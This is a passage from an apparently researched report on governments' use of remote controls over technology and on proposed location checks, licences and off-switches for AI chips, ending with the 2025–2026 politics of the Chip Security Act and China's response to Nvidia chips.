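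Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, the political scientists who asked about the F-35's supposed kill switch, focus more on who can use such a power at all. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), they start from the idea that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. SWIFT, a Belgium-based service that carries payment instructions between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016 because each new member made it more useful to the rest. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it, which they call the panopticon and chokepoint effects.

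Besides legal power over the hub, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that position. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries also have to agree. Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States and its allies could watch banks and cut them off through SWIFT, provided they acted together. On the internet, the United States could watch without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

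Their theory explains why the June order took effect so quickly, since every user of Claude depended on one American company. It also explains why shutter control weakened once foreign companies sold similar pictures. It is less useful for predicting when a state will act. The United States has had legal power over satellite companies and F-35 support for decades without formally using it against their customers. The institutional condition is also hard to test, because in hindsight almost any unused control can seem to have lacked the right institutions. The June order raises the opposite problem, because Commerce acted even though no law clearly covered AI models on a company's own servers.

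### What threats can hide

A government may also get what it wants by threatening to use a control. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) examines the effect of threats in economic sanctions, which scholars had widely judged a failure. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would give in after sanctions does better to give in beforehand, provided it believes the threat. Governments then mostly impose sanctions on the most stubborn targets, and studying only those cases makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

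Drezner tested this on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade, labour rights or the environment. In 69% of them, it never imposed sanctions. The target made significant concessions in 66.7% of those disputes, compared with 41.7% of the disputes in which sanctions went ahead. The gap was widest for labour rights, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did. For trade, the gap was not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient standard.

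These figures do not show that threatening works better than acting, since the two groups of targets differed. Drezner also notes that governments may not make threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. He could count threats only because American procedures in these areas put them on record. The standard data set on sanctions, which mostly covered security disputes, included only five cases out of 116 that ended at the threat stage.

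Nobody has a comparable record of threats to use remote controls. The theory is plausible for satellite companies and AI developers, which can avoid an order by giving an official what he wants. It does not apply where the control's purpose is to obtain or block something directly. Police cannot get a witness's name from an app by threatening it, and a Russian drone keeps flying until its connection fails. The Starshield speed limit may have been used on a stubborn target. If it was meant to stop Ukraine's attacks on refineries, it failed within a day.

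### A model of when to wait

None of these explanations says when the holder of a working control should save it for later. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analysed that choice for methods of breaking into a rival's computers, which often stop working once the victim notices. In each period, say a year, the holder knows the current stakes, *s*, which are what it would gain by acting now. It does not know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely different values are. The model has four other quantities:

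- *S* is the chance that the method will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P* is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it.
- *w* is the discount factor. If *w* is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.
- *V* is the value of having a working method at the start of a year, before the holder learns that year's stakes.

Acting now brings a gain of *s* and a chance *S* of still having the method next year, so it is worth *s* + *wSV*. Waiting brings no gain this year but keeps the method with probability *P*, so it is worth *wPV*. The holder is indifferent when the two are equal:

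*s* + *wSV* = *wPV*

Solving for *s* gives the threshold *T*, the level of stakes above which the holder should act:

*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*)

The difference *P* − *S* is how much using the method increases the risk of losing it. If use doesn't increase that risk, the threshold is zero and there is no reason to wait.

*V* depends in turn on the threshold. Axelrod and Iliev derive

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)]

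where Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and *G*(*T*) is the average gain in the years when they do.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − *T*, and the average gain is (1 + *T*)/2. Let *w* and *P* both be 0.9, and let *S* be 0.30, so that the holder will probably lose the control by using it. Then *T* = 0.54*V*, and putting this into the formula for *V* gives

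0.27*T*² − 0.73*T* + 0.27 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is a threshold of about 0.44, and *V* is about 0.82. If *S* is 0.85 instead, the threshold drops to about 0.10 and *V* rises to about 2.15. The holder would use the fragile control in about 56% of the years in which it still worked, and the durable control in about 90%.

If each use costs *c*, acting is worth *s* − *c* + *wSV*, and the threshold rises to *c* + *wV*(*P* − *S*). With a cost of 0.2, it rises from 0.44 to about 0.52 for the fragile control and from 0.10 to about 0.26 for the durable one. Both increases are smaller than the cost because the cost also makes the control less worth saving. The increase is larger for the durable control, whose holder had little other reason to hold back.

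Even with that drawback, the holder would use the fragile control in nearly half the years it worked, so these numbers don't explain why a power would stay idle for decades. Rare but enormous stakes come closer to explaining it. Axelrod and Iliev compare a die whose faces are worth 1 to 6 with one whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If *w* and *P* are both 0.9 and *S* is half of *P*, the holder should act on a roll worth 3 or more with the first die, but only on a roll worth 16 or 32 with the second.

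The hard part is estimating *S*, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In September 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics factories need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports at the time, and Japan released the captain within days. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon, because other countries began investing in their own supplies and China lost the ability to do the same again. That judgement now looks wrong, because other countries replaced Chinese supplies much more slowly than the paper assumed. When China restricted rare earth exports again in 2025, foreign carmakers had to halt some production.

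A University of Kent blog post published soon after the paper objected more generally that users of the model have to guess probabilities and "measure some unmeasurables". The model therefore can't be used to calculate when a particular government will act, but it can still show which way a change in survival or cost should push the decision.

The model leaves out much of what mattered in the table. It assumes the holder can act alone, but a legal ban stops a law-abiding holder whatever the stakes, and if several parties must agree, the most reluctant one sets the threshold. If the threat of using a control wins concessions, the holder has more reason to wait, which raises the threshold further. A government that can get the same result by simply asking has little to gain from a formal order, even when the stakes are very high.

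### How the predictors did

The harm a control would do to the government using it predicts fairly well whether it gets used. That harm is high or very high for five of the seven controls with no known use, but for only three of the nine that governments used. Internet shutdowns are the best counterexample, since governments keep ordering them despite the damage to their own economies. A ruler who fears losing power may accept almost any economic loss. Governments can also discover the harm late. The Pentagon learned what the GPS error would do to its own troops only after switching it on.

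Precision hardly differs between the two groups. Five of the nine used controls are precise, and so are at least four of the seven others. Precision seems to matter more for how long a government can keep a control on. SpaceX followed its speed limit with a list of approved terminals within days, and Commerce listed approved users of Mythos 5 two weeks after cutting everyone off. The GPS error could not be narrowed in this way, and the government's *Frequently Asked Questions* page on GPS says the military turned instead to "regional denial capabilities in lieu of global degradation". Iran's 86-day shutdown is the exception, though the state's main network stayed reachable.

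Nobody can observe survival after use for an idle control. Every idle control rated in the table has a low rating, as Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict, but those ratings are guesses. The cases with observed results are mixed. Wiretaps and shutdowns keep working, and governments keep using them. Yet Ukraine and SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals even though Russia was bound to look for a replacement; the advantage was worth having even for a few months.

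Whether a control survives also depends on politics. Singapore's police could still read TraceTogether data after the public learned of their access, but parliament took away much of their right to do so. American officials have sometimes given up a control deliberately. A promise not to use the GPS error, officially called *Selective Availability*, had not been enough to reassure civilian users. According to the government's page on the feature, leaving it off new satellites would make the 2000 decision to stop using it permanent and end those users' doubts.

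The number of people who must agree to use a control is, by itself, a poor predictor of how often governments use it. An American wiretap needs a prosecutor, a judge and a carrier, yet judges authorise well over a thousand a year. Shutter control needs only one cabinet secretary, but apparently no secretary has ever used it. Whether agreement is routine matters more. Courts and carriers handle wiretaps with standard forms and trained staff. An Australian capability notice needs two ministers and may lead to a lawsuit, and police there have relied on voluntary requests instead.

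Routine operation helps a government act quickly, because the channel already works and somebody knows how to use it. But it doesn't make use likely, since many idle controls also depend on channels that carry traffic every day. Yutong sends updates to its buses and the United States regularly sends new data to F-35 customers, but there is no sign that either has used the connection to disable anything.

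Regime type predicts shutdowns much better than it predicts anything else here. Nearly all the shutdowns in the African elections that Freyburg and Garbe studied happened in autocracies, and later work with V-Dem's ratings supports this. India is the best counterexample. But democracies were responsible for most of the other uses in the table, including wiretaps, the notice to Apple and the June order. Elections seem to restrain governments from cutting off their own voters. They protect foreigners much less, and foreigners were the intended targets of the GPS error and the June order.

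Crises do come before many uses of blunt controls. But the Gulf War led the Pentagon to suspend the GPS error, and police wiretap people in ordinary years. Crises are also so common that nearly any government action comes shortly after one. Higgs's argument would be easier to test if someone counted the crises in which governments had a control and did not use it.

When a formal power goes unused but its effects appear anyway, the best explanation is that the government used informal means. Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, also attribute the satellite companies' cooperation to the government's importance as a customer. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger study a related question, how a powerful country decides how far to press foreign firms and how far to press their governments. In the table, the pressure falls mostly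 on firms, probably because they hold most of the remote controls. Anthropic is the counterexample because, if David Sacks's account is right, officials asked first and used a formal order only when the company refused. Informal requests therefore keep a formal power unused only while companies cooperate.

### First use and expansion have different causes

Most first uses with a clear date followed a particular event, often within days. SpaceX introduced its speed limit four days after the train strike, and the June order came about a day after Amazon's warning reached the Treasury. A stabbing was enough for police in Singapore to request records, and a fall outside a restaurant was enough for police in Mainz, because requesting one set of records disturbs very few people. Governments have usually used controls that disrupt a whole population only after something larger, such as a war or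 mass protests, although school exams have become an exception.

An event led to the use of a remote control only when the key holder was willing or obliged to comply and the stakes justified the losses. This is roughly the threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's model, with the key holder's compliance added. It also fits the cases where controls have not been used. No event has yet made it worthwhile for the United States to ruin its own fighter exports, or for a Chinese bus company to lose its European customers.

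Expansion depended more on what the system already produced. Police wanted phone locations and guest lists because they often need such information. The GPS error could only make positions less accurate, so no other agency had a reason to adopt it, and its use never expanded even though the Pentagon kept it on for most of ten years. Frequent use therefore does not lead to expansion unless someone else wants what the control provides.

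Existing law made several expansions easy. Singapore's criminal procedure code already covered any data, and the American wiretap act had a clause for services that replaced the telephone, so the first new uses didn't require new legislation. Australia's ban apparently held, while Germany's failed at least once. A ban that leaves the useful data in place works only if officials know the rule and obey it.

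Expansion sometimes took only months. Singapore's police requested TraceTogether data within about three months of the app's release. The Starlink speed limit took nine months to reach Ukraine's military accounts, while wiretap access took more than ten years to reach broadband. SpaceX only had to change settings for accounts it already controlled, whereas the FCC had to make new rules for a whole industry and defend them in court.

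### What 19 controls can support

The table cannot support a reliable ranking of eight predictors. Cost correctly sorts 11 of the 16 controls that have a clear outcome, if one expects governments to use the cheaper ones and leave the expensive ones idle. But if all eight predictors were independent coin tosses, there would be an almost 60% chance that at least one would do as well.

The people who made the ratings also already knew the outcomes, so they may have rated a control as costly because nobody used it. The rows are not independent, since four come from the same pandemic and the United States is responsible for about half of the others. Idle controls are also underrepresented because they rarely make the news. Thousands of connected products could have been listed as idle cases alongside the Chinese buses, which would make use look much rarer.

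Comparisons that hold most things constant are more convincing. The same Australian police forces, dealing with the same kinds of company, almost always chose requests over capability notices, which supports the view that informal means matter. German police could have sought data from Luca or the Corona-Warn-App, and the only confirmed use involved Luca, the one that held names. The best comparison for how a control's drawbacks affect its use is the GPS error before and during the Gulf War. The control and its owner stayed the same, and the main change was that the error now affected American troops, who had to rely on civilian receivers.

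No comparison of that quality isolates the chance that a control still works after it has been used, which is central to Axelrod and Iliev's model. The rare earth case came closest, because the same country used the same kind of restriction twice, but the result contradicted what Axelrod and Iliev had expected.

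## How location checks, licences and off-switches on AI chips would work

None of the 19 controls in that comparison is built into an AI chip, but since 2023 researchers have designed several that would be. They call them hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that let an outside party check or restrict how the chip is used. By late 2026, location checks worked on real chips, while licences and off-switches for AI chips existed mainly as designs.

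### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

One of the earliest proposals dealt with what chips compute rather than where they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments could check compliance with agreed rules on training large AI models. A chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights. Developers would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the saved weights matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales, because anyone with a secret stock of chips could avoid the checks.

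In 2024 researchers turned to where chips were and who had permission to run them. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and a valid operating licence, where the rules required one. Researchers at RAND proposed similar licences. The same year, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared ways of finding out where a chip is.

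CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in use. iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps, and some companies sell hardware that needs a licence to run. But commercial security features rarely have to withstand a wealthy attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps. The 18 months ended in mid-2025, but a year later *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described the mechanisms for restricting chips as largely policy proposals.

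| Design | Key holder | If nobody acts | What it can reveal or stop | Chips already sold | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Whoever runs the servers, probably the manufacturer | Chip keeps working | Reveals rough location; stops nothing | Yes, for recent Nvidia chips | Prototypes, and an optional Nvidia service |
| Location check required to run | Manufacturer or regulator | Chip stops or slows | Reveals rough location; stops chips that fail | Proposed for new chips | Proposal |
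| Offline licence | Regulator, or several jointly | Chip stops or slows when the licence runs out | Reveals roughly how much a chip runs; stops all use | Possibly, if owners install an update | Detailed design |
| Embedded off-switch | Holders of the signing keys | Chip stops | The same as an offline licence | No | Detailed design |
| Guarantee processor | Whoever sets its rules | Depends on the rules | Can confirm or block particular kinds of work | Possibly, with added hardware | Needs research and development |

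### Timing a reply

IAPS preferred to locate a chip by timing how long a message takes to reach it and return. It rejected GPS because equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals. GPS signals also often fail to get through the walls of a data centre.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls the method a challenge-response protocol. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in the chip, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the signature in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange takes.

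Half of that time is the most that the signal can have spent travelling one way. If the round trip takes *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can't be more than

*d* = *vt*/2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is therefore within 1,000 km of where the signal was sent.

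Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips that it is not allowed to move to China, and someone takes them to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. A message from a server in Singapore would have to travel 5,200 km to reach the chips and return, which takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out Hong Kong. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would assume the chips could be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes Hong Kong.

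Short distances are harder to check. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and light in fibre could cross it and return in 1.3 milliseconds. Ordinary internet connections are much slower than this physical limit because they take detours and pass through busy equipment. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which they take six times as long as light in fibre. To get a reply within 6 milliseconds, a server must then be within 100 km of the chip, even though light in fibre could travel 600 km each way in that time. The chip's processing time also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be.

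If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, including Hong Kong or Singapore itself, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore treats timing as "one-sided evidence", which can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Delaying replies cannot make a chip in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore. It only widens the area where the chip might be, possibly to the whole globe, which AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests would itself look suspicious.

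### From a limit to an estimate

Several servers can narrow down the chip's location, because it must be inside all of their circles. They can also time messages between themselves to learn the usual delays in their region. An unsigned plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a method that draws a curve above about 95% of these measurements and uses it to turn delays into distances. Each server would use the fastest of about 20 replies. Officials would suspect a chip only if its results stayed odd for hours or days.

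The plan cites research that located devices in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 servers. A study in the United States achieved similar precision with 450 servers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports a bound of 79 km for one of Nvidia's recent B200 chips, which had many servers nearby, and 298 km for an older V100, which had fewer. These tests suggest that timing can usually identify the country a chip is in, except near a border.

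The narrower estimates are less certain because they assume that messages travel at normal internet speeds. An unusually fast connection could make a chip appear closer than it is. The wider circle is based on the speed of light, which no connection can exceed. A regulator that wants to accuse someone of smuggling should therefore use the wider circle when it is enough to settle the question.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, one of the main chips under American export controls. The demonstration used servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a working system might not need its own servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 version rudimentary. It is unclear from published accounts how precisely it located the chips or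 whether anyone tried to fool it. Nvidia has since developed its own version. Customers can choose whether to use it, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

The cost is small for an industry this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

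### What a location check can miss

A location check works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, often through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia. A smuggled chip might never contact a server. Officials need a registry of which chips should be responding, and where each one should be, to notice that it is missing.

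Some honest owners' chips will also stop responding to checks. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, about 4,500 chips in a registry of a million would break down each year. Others would not respond because they were in storage or in data centres deliberately cut off from the internet.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest following up with video tours, inspections, or an order to send a particular chip to an American embassy within a day or two. A dummy server can't sign a challenge, but it might fool an inspector who reads labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing ones.

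The private key is the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify a chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

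A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill requiring such checks, uses this point to distinguish them from the Clipper chip. A location check also can't switch a chip off by itself, but it can be part of a lock. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or limit a chip whose location nobody could confirm, much as some printers accept only cartridges from their own region. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Under such a rule, a slow network could stop an honest owner's chip by delaying its reply.

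### Licences that run out

An offline licence can stop a chip that has no internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that uses only firmware:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and grants a fixed quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
2. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the regulator's signature and its own identity, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
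3. The chip stores the number, adds the cycles to its allowance and runs normally while counting them down.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts just under a week. An owner whose chips are offline could apply by email and carry the new licences in by hand.

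The length of a licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. Weekly licences would let a regulator stop a chip within a week, as long as the owner had no spare licences. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators could ask for proof that the owner has used the earlier ones.

Existing chips may not have enough spare memory for frequent renewals. To prevent reuse, a chip has to record each licence in memory that nobody can rewrite, and Petrie guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per licence, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences of about 18 days each to last five years. The chip could instead create a new licence request each time it starts, but its owner would then need to contact the regulator more often.

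A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an expired chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. The owner could presumably still save files and load a new licence, but could not train a leading model.

Petrie thinks H100s could probably support this kind of licence, because Nvidia's documents describe the main security features it needs. He estimated in April 2024 that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six. Getting owners to install it would be harder. A government could require the update, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These measures wouldn't persuade smugglers, whose chips aren't under warranty, so firmware licences suit new exports much better than chips that have already been smuggled.

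Petrie wants regulators to issue the licences, because a manufacturer might not want to refuse its own customers. But the manufacturer would still have a good deal of control, because it signs the firmware, which contains the public key that the chip uses to recognise the regulator's signature. If the manufacturer could replace the firmware, it could also replace the regulator's key, and so could anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key.

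### Thousands of locks on one chip

A single flaw can defeat a firmware lock. In 2025, Petrie proposed an off-switch made of thousands of small "security blocks" built into the chip's circuits. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which is much harder than finding one flaw.

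Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. They reply with a signed licence that works only for that block and that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance and counts down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. Because each licence is tied to one random number, an owner can't reuse licences or stockpile them.

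The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would also hold no secret for an attacker to extract, because checking a signature takes only a public key.

Issuing the licences would be a much larger job. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for every block. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign messages at that rate, but the keys would have to be in constant use, which makes them harder to protect than keys in a vault. To prevent an interrupted connection from immediately stopping the chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

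Manufacturers could not add the blocks to existing chips, and Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. The public keys would be part of the circuit, so nobody could change who authorises a chip after it left the factory. That protects the switch from tampering, but a government would have to choose the key holders years before it knew what dispute they would face.

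### Rules that can change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes a more flexible control, a separate "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that protects both from tampering. It could encrypt and sign data about the chip's work, so that an owner could prove facts about a training run without handing over the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a computation, and its operators could change the rules by updating its software.

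This design could reveal or stop far more than a location check, but it is harder to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that the processor needs a reliable clock for any rule that depends on time, a secure source of random numbers, and enough speed to keep up with the checks. Ansari warns that a single processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip down. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

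In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the greatest advantages in agreements between countries. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose making offline licences and built-in computing limits part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, though they do not assume that the technology or the political will exists yet. Governments that distrust each other would be unlikely to accept controls that only one of them could operate.

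### When several parties must agree

Chips can require signatures from more than one key holder. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each licence. A thief would then need to steal several keys, and no regulator could authorise a chip alone.

If a chip is locked by default, requiring more of the key holders to sign each licence renewal makes it easier to switch off. Suppose there are *n* key holders and a licence needs *m* signatures. Any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can shut the chips down by refusing, because too few are left to sign. With three regulators and two required signatures, it takes two refusals. If all three must sign, one refusal is enough.

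With a default-open control, by contrast, each additional signature required makes it harder to send an "off" command. Zittrain's scheme for military weapons would have had the same effect in the UN Security Council, where a veto could block a decision not to renew. Before sharing control of AI chips, two rival governments would have to decide whether both must agree to keep the chips running or to stop them.

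If three parties each hold a key and all three must sign, accidentally losing one key disables every chip that depends on it. Requiring only two signatures lets the chips survive that loss, but a thief then needs only two keys instead of three.

### How close the designs are to use

Experts disagree about how soon even the simplest design, location checks, could be ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take two to four years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives location tracking built into hardware its lowest readiness rating, the one for technology without a working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald, writing after the H100 demonstration, think a system could be running in about a year.

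Much of this disagreement is about who would be trying to defeat the check. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling riskier and more expensive, and a check that some people can evade may still do that. Barnett and colleagues are considering an international halt to dangerous AI work, in which a government might assign its best engineers to defeating the check. The H100 demonstration is good evidence that a check could hinder smuggling, but very little evidence that it could withstand that kind of government effort.

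The same distinction matters for licences and off-switches. CNAS suggested starting with firmware, then making chips that show when someone has tampered with them, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. Ansari considers visible signs of tampering a sensible standard for international agreements, as long as inspectors can visit. Chips in a country that refuses inspections would need much stronger hardware protection, which nobody has yet shown to work on an AI chip.

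Even a finished design would take years to have much effect because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, chips without these controls will keep running long after new ones have them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the controls. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

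## Chip tracking in Washington and Beijing, 2025 to December 2026

In early December 2026 no American law required location checks on AI chips, but they were close to becoming compulsory for some buyers. Congressional leaders had agreed to add a bill on tracking exported chips to the annual defence bill, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run its monitoring software. One of the bill's sponsors had originally also wanted chips that would not start without a licence, and Nvidia had first offered its software to help customers look after their own machines.

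### From a boot lock to a study

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed computer chips as a physicist, described his plan on 5 May 2025 in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The Commerce Department would have six months to write rules requiring checks that chips were where their export licences allowed, and preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up. The startup lock would be much harder to build than the location check, but Foster wanted discussions on both to begin.

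At the time, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in the chips, and two people who knew Google's operations said it tracked its own AI chips. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS proposal for licensed chips, said only that a check would show roughly which country a chip was in. He thought that was still far more than was known by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that enforces export controls. BIS could set aside the chips that were very probably where they belonged and investigate the rest.

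Foster and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act later that month. It kept the location check but not the boot lock. U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, prints the original text alongside the new. The original text would have required officials to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to require any of these mechanisms he judged appropriate.

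Those further mechanisms could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the secretary considered appropriate. Such broad wording meant officials could have used a tool for catching smugglers to pressure an ally, without going back to Congress.

The July draft removed the study of ways to alter illegally obtained chips. It also stated that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require features that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing lets a device work only inside a permitted area.

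### Beijing's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell it in China under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical findings, and nobody has publicly shown that an H20 contains tracking or remote shutdown technology. A proposal in Congress had made Chinese officials more suspicious of chips already on sale, months before any committee voted on it.

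Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a reply headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that Nvidia's chips did not have such controls and never should, which answered Washington as well as Beijing. He cited the Clipper chip, the American encryption chip with a government back door, as a failure not to be repeated, and warned that hackers would look for any switch built into the hardware. Clipper is a better comparison for Foster's boot lock than for a location check, which only reports where a chip is.

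Reber also rejected a comparison between hardware back doors and the feature that finds a lost phone, arguing that the phone's owner chooses to use that feature. He did not object to monitoring software that ran with the customer's knowledge and consent.

Chinese officials then began discouraging purchases. In August 2025 they reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. By November, officials had reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

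Fear of a hidden switch explains the August advice well, since a government has good reason to keep suspect chips out of its own systems. It explains the November rule less well, because that rule excluded all foreign chips and helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. The summons also came only about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, which suggests other motives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A government trying to build its own chip industry would have wanted to discourage H20 purchases even if it trusted the chips.

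China's next actions also suggest that distrust was not the whole explanation. In January 2026 the United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Chinese customs reportedly held up the chips at first, but officials then let several large companies buy some. The officials may have considered the risk acceptable for private companies that badly needed computing power. People who bought smuggled Nvidia chips evidently accepted the risk too, even though Washington had strong reason to want those chips switched off.

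Nvidia's sales in China have since shrunk. By December 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, although it had made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Security worries probably explain the limits on government use, and industrial policy probably explains much of the rest, but only Chinese officials know how much each mattered.

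### What the House committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling charges, which named a co-founder of the company. Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee* gave the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. No report mentions any opposition.

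The revised bill had longer deadlines and looser wording than the original. Rehman (2026) compared the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and attributed the longer deadlines to industry pressure, though she offered this as an assumption. In June, Huizenga loosened the wording again in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which proposed adding the bill to the House's defence bill.

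| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year | One year |
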